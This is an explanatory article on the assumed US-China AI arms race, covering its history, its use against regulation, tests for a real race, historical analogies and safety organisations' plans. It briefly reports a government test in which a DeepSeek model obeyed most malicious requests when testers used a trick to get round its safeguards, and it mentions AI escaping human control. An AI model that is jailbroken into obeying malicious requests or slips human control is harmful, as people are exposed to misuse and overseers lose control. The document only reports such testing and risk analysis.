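# The assumption of an AI arms race with China and its place in AI safety strategy

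## How the idea of an AI race with China took hold

The assumption of an AI arms race with China is the belief that China is competing with the United States to build the most advanced artificial intelligence first, and would take the lead if the United States slowed down. This belief matters to AI safety because most safety measures take time. Testing a model before release can take weeks or months, and a pause in development takes longer. If a rival keeps building in the meantime, a measure meant to reduce the danger could leave a less careful country in the lead.

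One example is the campaign against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that was the first proposal in the United States that would have required AI companies to safety-test powerful models before releasing them. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to lobby against the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Politicians make the same argument about the country as a whole. Vice President JD Vance has warned that if America pauses to work on safety, its people could end up "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", as quoted in Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, a reprint of an article from the legal-affairs site Lawfare that rejects the premise.

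The premise of an AI race with China depends on several claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true. Chinese leaders must want the most advanced AI first, and Chinese companies must pursue it, whether or not the government directs them to. Those companies must be close enough behind American companies to overtake them, and Chinese regulation must not slow them much. The Chinese government must also be likely to respond to American restraint by pressing ahead.

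### Terms and institutions

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that many researchers expect AGI within a decade and a few maintain that it is already here. The usual Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", so a Chinese official who uses it may mean a broadly useful tool rather than a machine that equals a human.

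A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. The lead is the number of months between the release of one country's best models and the release of equally capable models in the other. Developers of open-weight models, such as the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run the models. Diffusion is the spread of AI through industry and public services, as distinct from the development of more capable models.

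Three Chinese government bodies come up repeatedly in the debate. The State Council is the central government's cabinet and issues national plans. The National Development and Reform Commission is the top economic planning body. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet and writes many of the rules for AI services open to the public. The leadership of the Communist Party, headed by Xi Jinping, has authority over all three.

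### From a Chinese plan to American chip controls

American fear of losing an AI race dates from 2017. In July, China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. In September, Russian President Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would lead the world. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites both events in describing a rise in "arms race" rhetoric. The US defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS placed a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that ranked the contest equal to or above the space race.

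*An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned early on that talk of a race, as well as an actual race, could tempt developers to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict. It also acknowledged that this talk reflected real shifts in strategy, including China's announcement of ambitious national goals. The concession is notable because Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who works on AI risk, later became the best-known critic of the race premise.

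The idea that China was racing to build AGI, rather than seeking leadership in AI more generally, also appeared in 2017. According to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars in public funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

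Over the next few years the defence establishment took up the idea of an AI race with China. In 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper called on technology firms to work with the military because of China's ambitions. Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a federal body chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, reported that the United States was not sufficiently prepared. The commission asked for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter limits on sales of chipmaking equipment.

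Those limits are export controls, legal restrictions on selling abroad the advanced chips that train and run large models and the machines that make such chips. A seller needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, which may refuse it. The Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on China in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rules also covered foreign firms, and they stopped TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the world's best chips, from selling advanced ones to China. The US government could insist on this because TSMC depends on equipment from the United States and its allies. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which describes this mechanism, calls the early restrictions weak because Chinese buyers still obtained a substantial number of chips through legal loopholes and smuggling.

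People worried about catastrophic AI risk helped to write this policy of holding China back, so the idea of a race did not reach AI safety from outside. *WIRED* traced the key work on the controls to a handful of people who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown think tank, and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at Oxford and worked for Schmidt's commission. Open Philanthropy, a foundation focused on global catastrophic risks, funded the Georgetown centre and the research organisation RAND, both of which advised people around the administration.

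### What "winning" came to mean

After ChatGPT's release, the idea spread among officials in Washington that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever reached it first a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a technological lead large enough to dominate all rivals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sets out the reasoning in steps. AI systems take over most AI research, progress starts to compound, and a small gap between the leader and the follower widens by itself. The leader then uses its better AI to build weapons and defences, perhaps including defences that make a rival's nuclear missiles useless, until it can disable its opponents with little harm to itself. If each step holds, a rival that is a few months behind at the critical time can never catch up.

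Under President Biden, the idea of an AI race with China became close to doctrine. In January 2025, Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation with his senior officials "came back to China", and Biden insisted in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead in AI. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had gone further in its 2024 report, recommending a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that by 2025 policymakers and most think tanks had adopted this winner-takes-all view.

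The Trump administration continued to describe AI as a race but changed what winning meant. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", opens by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It says the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. That passage does not define winning as reaching AGI, and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". A stack here means the chips, data storage and models that a customer buys together, and Phenomenal World (2025) describes exporting it worldwide as the administration's revised priority. China Focus'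 *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* notes that the Action Plan also directs agencies to promote American AI abroad and to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies.

Chip policy followed the new definition. Selling China the means to train large models makes no sense if the aim is to reach AGI first, but if the aim is a world that depends on American products, China is a customer too. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than on chips China had learned to build itself. In December 2025 the administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in return for 25 percent of the proceeds. The following month the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would deny licences for advanced chips and began to judge applications case by case. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction*,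 which reports both steps, finds them hard to reconcile with the Action Plan's stated goal of technological leadership.

Although the slogan has stayed the same, its change in meaning matters for safety policy. A safety rule that causes a six-month delay might lose everything if the race is to build AGI first, but if the race is for market share, the delay loses some sales, which a company can win back. An official who invokes "the race" to oppose a testing requirement while also approving chip exports to China is therefore using the urgency of the race to AGI to justify a policy based on market share.

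The AGI-first view has nevertheless survived. In September 2026 Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" while turning aside calls for regulation. The same month Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay in favour of pacing, or deliberately slowing frontier development to gain time for safety work. He argued that democracies could slow down only as far as the American lead over China allowed. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, reports that several people in Washington responded that the United States should first widen its lead, through stricter export controls and measures to stop Chinese firms from training on the outputs of American models, and would then be comfortable with pacing. When asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues that the threshold depends on anxiety and so moves whenever news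 from China is alarming.

### China as an argument against regulation

Companies began using the idea of a race with China in domestic policy debates early on. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over misuse of Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology firms, found that the same argument was used against antitrust and data privacy rules and in favour of state support for AI development. According to the institute, a sporadic talking point became an institutional position, backed by joint initiatives of government, the military and industry.

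Opponents of SB 1047 also invoked competition with China. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, but opponents had raised many other objections, so the veto alone doesn't show how much the China argument contributed. The following year Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. The head of one trade association called it "important in the race against China", and supporters ran advertisements warning against letting China get the upper hand. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements on the same theme. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

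OpenAI's submission to the government on the AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in support of every proposal. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) singles out one of these proposals, to relax copyright limits on training data, as a case of a company using the AGI race to resist a specific rule. Copyright law has little to do with military power. The proposal can still be linked to national security because more data makes better models, but by that standard almost any rule on AI companies becomes a national security question.

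Members of both parties in Congress describe AI as a contest with China. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the Republican Ted Cruz said that America "has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said that "we want to win against China". Sam Altman of OpenAI, who testified, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, explained the incentive to invoke China when she told Transformer, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

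### The case that the race is a fiction

The fullest attempt to document this history is "When the Chips Are Down", an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Liu summarised it in Transformer, an AI policy publication that Hashim edits. By her account, the paper traces how technology companies used the idea of a race with China from 2017 onward, in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings, and connects it to the export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation they wanted. The summary also describes how money and careers link firms and foundations to officials.

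It describes two networks. The one around the Biden administration included Schmidt, RAND, the Georgetown centre, Open Philanthropy and Anthropic. Most of them were concerned about AGI and favoured denying China chips. The one around the Trump administration includes Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI, associates of the investor Peter Thiel, and Nvidia, which argues that America wins by selling chips. Both networks appeal to a race with China, but they have drawn opposite conclusions from it about chip exports.

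This evidence is good at showing who promoted the idea of a race and what they stood to gain, but weaker at showing whether they influenced policy. Schmidt's commission recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in 2021, people from its circle entered government, and controls followed in 2022. Industry influence could explain that sequence, but officials may also have looked at China's military programmes and reached the same view themselves. The summary's claim that a cluster of leaders and foundations "appear to have shaped" the administration's thinking is suitably cautious.

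In his own paper, "The Most Dangerous Fiction", Ó hÉigeartaigh identifies assumptions behind the strong form of the race story, including that AI can speed up AI research and that a lead, past some point, can last indefinitely. He does not dismiss these assumptions, and in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he calls it plausible that AI will at some stage let the leader consolidate a lasting global advantage. But he denies that China is racing to build AGI. In The Wire China, he and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argue that most influential policy advisers in China do not think AGI is imminent, that the country's top leaders have not made AGI a national priority, and that there are no signs of a large state investment on the Manhattan Project model. They write that American companies are racing one another to AGI, "with the spectre of Chinese AGI used as justification".

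On this view, the fiction is dangerous because it could be self-fulfilling. If Chinese leaders read that Washington seeks dominance through AI, they have a reason to start the programme that Washington fears. Some anecdotal evidence supports this. Samm Sacks was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan appeared, and a Chinese participant told her meeting that the plan's first line made life very hard for people in China who advocate safety guardrails. Xiao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that talk of a race deepens mistrust between the two countries. Neither account shows that Chinese policy has changed as a result.

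### Interest and the security case

Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* goes straight from the lobbying record to the conclusion that the threat is invented. The article cites a poll in which 71 percent of Americans oppose the building of AI data centres near them, infers that the industry badly needs a justification, and calls the China threat "nothing more than a performative manipulation". The poll is evidence that the industry has a motive to promote the threat, but it has no bearing on what anyone in Beijing intends.

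A speaker's interests affect how much weight their word deserves. If a company would warn of a Chinese race whether or not there was one, its warning should barely change a listener's estimate. Altman's reported claim of 2017 is very weak evidence for this reason, though that does not show the claim is false. Finding out whether China has an AGI programme requires looking at Chinese budgets, orders and computing resources, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are most useful when they do this.

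The same discount applies to claims from the other side. Nvidia calls export controls "misguided" and would sell more chips without them. The Chinese government gains if Washington decides that China is not racing and relaxes the controls. Transformer also has a declared interest, since its primary funder is Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy. But its article goes against that interest, because it criticises a policy that the foundation's grantees helped to bring about.

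People with no commercial interest in the race premise also hold it, and they have reasons. Xi Jinping told a study session in October 2018 that China should occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". Kennedy (2025), in *AI Diplomacy in a Divided World*, points to Chinese data laws that compel firms to share sensitive information with the state, and to "civil-military fusion", the policy of making civilian technology available to the armed forces. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes Beijing's AI discourse as less abstract and more concerned with industry than Washington's, which supports the sceptics. It also reports that Chinese leaders want AI to advance their military capabilities, and judges that China will probably remain at least a close second. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, disputes much of the American strategy but accepts that the concerns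 behind it are genuine.

The security case also does not depend on China racing today, which makes it harder to refute than its critics sometimes allow. A government with strong laboratories, a large industrial base and authority over its companies could change course quickly once AGI looked close. If the country that lost could never catch up, an American official might reasonably refuse to rely on China's current planning documents, even while believing them.

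High stakes also count against racing. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing raises the chances of war and of humans losing control of AI altogether, and human extinction would be at least as permanent as a Chinese victory. An official who treats a small probability of Chinese dominance as decisive has to treat a small probability of losing control the same way. Since the size of the possible loss cannot settle the matter, the choice depends on how likely each outcome is. Judging the likelihood of Chinese dominance requires evidence about China that has mostly been missing from the American debate.

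## What would make the rivalry an arms race

Some scholars of international relations define "arms race" precisely enough to measure, though politicians use the term loosely. The political scientist Michael Wallace wrote in 1979 that an arms race involves "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays of two or more nations". The growth must come from the rivalry, not domestic causes, and the countries must have roughly comparable capabilities. Wallace took 4 to 5 percent a year, after inflation, as normal growth in defence spending. In an arms race the rate exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 to 25 percent. Other scholars choose different thresholds, but many also look for unusually fast growth, as in the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War.

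In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) applied Wallace's definition to military AI and concluded that there was no arms race. He cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put the share at roughly 1 percent. The Pentagon's requests for AI funding more than doubled between 2021 and 2024. But Wallace's threshold applies to a country's whole military budget, and AI is too small a part of it for that growth to change the total much.

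Scharre thinks "security dilemma" describes the situation better. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, and they may respond in kind. This can happen without a surge in spending.

Neither concept quite captures what worries people in AI safety. Most of the money for frontier AI comes from private companies that are not buying weapons, and Scharre argues that counting it would make the word "arms" even less apt. Someone who expects AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage could answer that a data centre may matter more than a naval fleet. To assess that claim, it helps to ignore military budgets and ask whether the contest has the structure of a race. It does if at least two parties are trying to win, they share a goal, the first to reach it gets a prize, and each side speeds up because of the other.

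### Four tests

**At least two parties.** "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win", writes Ó hÉigeartaigh, as quoted by Amadori and colleagues. A state programme with a budget and a deadline would make China a competitor in this sense, as would computing clusters built to match the largest American ones. Having good AI companies is not enough. If Chinese developers could afford more computing power but bought only enough to serve their customers, that would be evidence against a race. If a Chinese company were trying to win but the Chinese government were not, the race would be between firms, not states.

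**A shared goal.** Orders, budgets or internal speeches aimed at building AI that can replace skilled humans would show that China shares the goal. Using the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* in a speech would not be enough, because it can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". Plans that set targets only for factories, hospitals and numbers of users would be evidence against a shared goal. A country with such plans might still come close to AGI, since the same models can serve both purposes, but it would not have chosen to race for it.

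**Coming first would have to matter much more than coming second.** In most industries, countries compete without treating second place as a disaster. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that no American car policy rests on the need to win a "car race" against China. The essay gives two reasons why AI might be different. Developers who care about alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intended) may need to reach dangerous capabilities before developers who don't. A small head start might also compound, as the AGI-first view assumes.

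Writers disagree about how large the prize must be. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage, which requires enough superiority for "complete world domination". It notes that Dario Amodei has instead written about "robust military superiority", which is a lower bar.

In *The Great AI Game*, Späth (2026) accepts that there is a prize. He says AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, though other countries can get what they need without building frontier models. He also describes a "rubber-band dynamic" in which open models close the gap to the frontier within months. These two claims are consistent only if the leader can gain something decisive during those months or stop others from copying its models. A commentator for the Lowy Institute doubts that the advantage would be decisive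 immediately, and so expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence. Graylin notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. The rivalry would pass this test only if the leader's AI sped up its research faster than followers could copy the results. It would fail if followers kept matching each release and the leader gained only some extra sales.

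**In an arms race, each side speeds up because of the other.** *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) calls the alternative "parallel modernization", in which two countries adopt the same technology for their own reasons. The difference affects the risk of war, because the historical link between arms races and war depends partly on whether the competition was reciprocal and whether the countries were already rivals, as the United States and China are. Chinese budget increases or relaxed rules would be evidence of reciprocity if they followed American moves, officials justified them by those moves, and they stopped when the Americans slowed down. Growth that tracked domestic profits or labour shortages would point to modernization. American officials constantly cite China, but American companies also hurry because of each other, so it is hard to say how much of their speed China explains.

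### Five competitions with one name

People who speak of "the AI race" may mean any of five competitions.

| Competition | Who competes | What counts as winning |
|---|---|---|
| State rivalry to reach AGI | The American and Chinese governments | Having AGI or superintelligence first |
| Military procurement | Armed forces and their suppliers | Fielding better weapons, targeting and logistics |
| Competition among American companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others | The best models, the most revenue and investment |
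| Diffusion | Whole economies | Higher productivity from widespread use |
| Export markets | Chipmakers, cloud providers and model developers | Foreign customers who build on their products |

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing mainly on efficiency, adoption and "physical integration", the use of AI in devices and machines. Their models are being adopted abroad as well. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Physical integration covers cars with voice assistants, phones that can order food by operating other apps, robotaxis, and humanoid robots that Chinese firms are trying to produce by the thousand. According to the paper, people in China discuss AGI less than people in America do, although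 DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu do discuss it.

Download counts are good evidence of success in export markets but almost no evidence of a race to AGI. A developer in Japan or Kenya may choose Qwen simply because it is free and good enough. Similarly, the lack of a Chinese state programme to build AGI would not rule out commercial or military competition, since American firms could still lose customers to Chinese ones and the Chinese armed forces could still be buying AI.

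Efficiency is more ambiguous, because the techniques that make models cheap enough to win customers also help a laboratory short of chips stay near the frontier. Chinese laboratories have learned to store a model's numbers less precisely, which can halve the memory it needs. Brookings reports that DeepSeek's V3.2 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 on complex reasoning, despite probably using much less computing power. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, may partly explain this.

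Brookings attributes China's approach partly to government policy, including the AI+ Initiative, a programme for spreading AI through the economy. It also cites necessity, since export controls and smaller budgets make it nearly impossible for Chinese firms to match American computing power. To the extent that necessity explains the approach, the approach doesn't show what Chinese companies would do with more chips.

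Military AI overlaps with the commercial competition but is distinct from it. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* says that profit drives the leading companies and that they are not building weapons. But Späth reports that in February 2026 the Pentagon's Maven system, which uses Anthropic's Claude, helped planners select more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. A model built to win customers can therefore be militarily useful soon after release. The Maven example does not show that military demand caused anyone to build the model, or that either government is racing to AGI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said military AI "is going to be a race" as he ordered the integration of AI into military systems, according to Lawfare.

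### The German bomb and the missile gap

American governments have twice rushed to build a weapon because they mistakenly believed a totalitarian rival was ahead or might soon be. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) uses the two cases as a warning about AI.

In 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard urged President Roosevelt to support atomic research, fearing that Germany would build a bomb first. Roosevelt approved a bomb programme in October 1941. In June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme. His advisers thought a bomb would take three to four years, too late to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers elsewhere. The Allies had no serious competitor from then on, but they did not know it. By 1944 the Manhattan Project was taking 0.4 percent of American GDP.

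Toward the end of that year, intelligence indicated that Germany had no bomb near completion. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned this, but almost everyone else stayed. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, the project had a large staff, a nearly finished weapon and another purpose, ending the war with Japan. The first test took place in July, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. Learning that a rival is not racing may not stop a programme that began because of that rival.

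The Bulletin nevertheless says that the scientists were "surely right" to press for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew. A German monopoly would have been catastrophic, and waiting for better intelligence could have taken too long. The failure to reconsider the decision was a bigger fault than the decision itself. The programme also helped another rival, the Soviet Union, which used stolen American secrets to build the bomb it tested in August 1949.

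The "missile gap" began with real Soviet achievements. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. In November an advisory panel warned President Eisenhower that the United States was falling behind. American intelligence agencies expected several hundred Soviet ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. According to Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear planner at RAND, a 1961 intelligence estimate put the number at four, all at a single site. The United States had about forty ICBMs at the time.

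The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Officials had sidelined doubts from the US Army and Navy. The American build-up looks like what the political scientist Charles Glaser calls suboptimal arming, a build-up poorly matched to a state's actual security environment. The build-up hastened the time when a president would have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. The Soviet Union expanded its own missile force later in the 1960s, possibly in response, although the order of events does not prove it.

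The missile gap is the closer parallel to AI. Germany lacked the resources for a bomb, whereas the Soviet Union could have built many more missiles and chose not to. China likewise has capable laboratories, so the uncertainty is mostly about what its leaders have decided. The comparison breaks down in several places:

- An analyst could count missiles. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is hard to count and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. A photograph of a data centre does not show what the computers inside are training.
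- On the other hand, Chinese companies publish many of their best models, and anyone can test them. Khrushchev's bluff would be harder to sustain with an open-weight model, though a secret project could still escape notice.
- The atomic bomb and the ICBM were government weapons with no customers. Brookings puts the AI spending that four American companies have announced for 2026 at $650 billion, roughly 2 percent of American GDP. Proof that China was not racing would remove one justification for that spending, but the companies would still be competing with each other.

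These two cases also cannot show how often such fears are wrong, because the Bulletin chose them as examples of error. Governments have also underestimated their rivals. American analysts expected the Soviet Union to take about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years.

### Race talk and real races

Even a mistaken belief in a race can do damage, because a developer who wrongly believes that a rival is about to overtake it has the same reason to skip tests as one who is right. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh therefore treat talk of a race as a danger in its own right, and consider other ways of describing AI development that might encourage cooperation.

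The distinction between a real arms race and mere talk of one matters because the remedies differ. If only the talk is dangerous, better information about China could reduce the danger, and the United States could slow down without anyone's agreement. In a real race, both sides could understand each other perfectly and still test too little, because whichever side paused to run more tests would fall behind. They would need an agreement and a way to check that each side was keeping it.

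Even if the race and the talk of a race both ended, developers would still have other reasons to hurry. Scharre describes the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft whose developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. The programme's manager blamed the pressure to meet a funding deadline, not a foreign competitor.

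### Three kinds of rival

For safety policy, the most important question is what China would do if the United States slowed down. If China is a committed racer, which would race whatever its rival did, and is close enough behind, American restraint could hand it the lead. If it is a reactive racer, which would race only if its rival did, restraint could end the race, provided that Chinese leaders can see it and believe it. If it is a non-racer, which would not race in either case, restraint carries the least risk, though Chinese companies would keep improving their models for commercial reasons and could eventually overtake the United States if it stopped altogether.

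The race premise treats China as a committed racer that would take the lead if the United States slowed down. Such a country would not be speeding up because of the United States, so the rivalry would fail the fourth test of an arms race. A rivalry with a reactive racer would pass that test, but mutual restraint also has the best chance with that kind of rival. Slowing down could therefore be unsafe even if the rivalry is not an arms race, and it could be effective even if the rivalry is one.

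Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" and warn the United States against provoking it. That warning makes sense if China is a reactive racer, meaning it would race in response to the United States but has not yet started. Avoiding provocation would not change whether China races if it were a committed racer or if nothing could make it race.

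A country that races only because its rival does may be mistaken about what the rival is doing. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning them in 1972, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly because its leaders assumed that the Americans were cheating. To Washington, the Soviet Union would have looked like a country that would race whatever its rival did. The two kinds of rival also look alike while the United States and China are both building as fast as they can, so we can't tell from China's current pace which kind it is.

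## How safety organisations' plans rely on the race

Nobody knows whether China would keep racing if the United States slowed down, but anyone who writes a plan for making advanced AI safe has to assume an answer. Safety organisations, meaning the laboratories, institutes, funders and campaign groups that say reducing severe AI risk is a main purpose, have made very different assumptions. Anthropic wants the United States to deny China chips and stay at least a year ahead. The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios about AI, wants the two governments to agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Both groups think AI could be catastrophic, so much of their disagreement is about China.

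### The argument in six premises

People who think that safety requires staying ahead of China rely on some or all of six premises:

1. China aims to build AGI first.
2. The Chinese state can direct the effort.
3. China is close enough behind to overtake the United States.
4. China would take less care over safety.
5. Whoever builds AGI first gains lasting power.
6. China would not match American restraint.

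If all six are true, people who care about safety seem to have good reason to help the United States, or the most careful American company, stay ahead.

*Against racing to AGI* reconstructs the case for racing from four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that a country gains a decisive strategic advantage if it controls AGI while its competitors do not, that a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some other country is racing for it or probably will. None of these assumptions is about which country is more careful, so a Chinese official could use the argument as easily as an American one. For people whose main fear is an AI catastrophe, the argument depends on the further premise that China would take less care. Someone who fears losing control of AI has little reason to mind who builds it first unless one builder is more careful.

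Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who wrote that paper, set out the racer's view of the choice as a table of payoffs. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one side races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 2 rather than 0), yet both are worse off if both race than if neither does. They reject this picture of AI, and they attach little weight to the numbers beyond their order.

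The prisoner's dilemma treats China's choice as fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that American restraint would change it. Suppose that China races if the United States does, but holds back with probability *p* if the United States holds back. Racing then gives the United States a payoff of 2, while holding back gives it 3*p* on average, so restraint is better if *p* is more than two-thirds. If a race increases the risk of losing control of AI so much that each side's payoff from it falls to 1, restraint is better if *p* is more than one-third. Two people who agree on how likely China is to reciprocate can therefore disagree about racing because one of them is more worried about losing control of AI.

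The argument also depends on the leader being able to control what it builds. Amadori and colleagues use this to distinguish a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect the first builder of superintelligence to dominate the world, from an "extinction doctrine", whose supporters expect the AI to escape control whoever builds it. Writers who favour staying ahead sometimes say little about control. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without trying to argue for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

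We can find out which premises a plan depends on by testing them one at a time. For each premise, we suppose that it is false and the others are true, and ask whether there would still be good reason to make the plan's main recommendation.

### Anthropic and the coalition of democracies

In "Machines of Loving Grace", a 2024 essay mostly about AI's potential benefits, Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", an idea that, according to Transformer, he credited to a draft from RAND. A coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly and keep key chips away from its rivals. It would then let authoritarian countries choose between converting to liberal democracy, with a share of AI's economic benefits, and facing a military with superior AI. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the democracies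 dominant.

This plan fails if being first doesn't bring lasting power. An authoritarian government that expected to catch up within a year or two could refuse the offer and wait. China's aims matter less, because Amodei wanted democracies to be stronger than any autocracy and did not need evidence about Beijing's intentions to argue for that. If China turned out not to want to reach AGI first, there would be less reason to hurry, but still some reason to keep chips from it as a precaution.

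After DeepSeek came close, in some respects, to the performance of American frontier models at lower cost, Amodei addressed China specifically in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that this made export controls more important and did not undermine the case for them. DeepSeek's success was good evidence that China was close behind, but poor evidence of what China wanted. A supporter of controls could also have cited a weak DeepSeek model as a sign that the controls were working.

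Tarun Chhabra, a former Biden official who had joined Anthropic, made a similar case to the Senate that December. He testified that China was investing heavily in energy, talent and computing power, and meaningfully lagged only in computing power (Chhabra, 2025). If so, the United States can hold China back only through chips.

Anthropic made its fullest case in May 2026 in *2028*, which describes two futures. In the good one, the United States has tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the bad one, the United States has done neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

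The most detailed evidence concerns how China keeps up with the United States. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced American chips to China. The *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. American law doesn't prevent this, because it covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Anthropic also cites an analysis which found that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. These figures support Anthropic's claim that China depends on American technology to keep up, and suggest that China would struggle to overtake the United States if it lost access to that technology.

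Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. This is good evidence that Chinese companies have been less careful with the models they release today. It is weaker evidence of how the Chinese state would handle a system that it believed could threaten its rule.

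The evidence that China wants to build AGI first is weaker. Anthropic points to tens of billions of dollars in spending on AI and chips, military writing about "intelligentization", and the Communist Party's ambition to make China the leading AI power. A government could do all of that without trying to build AGI first.

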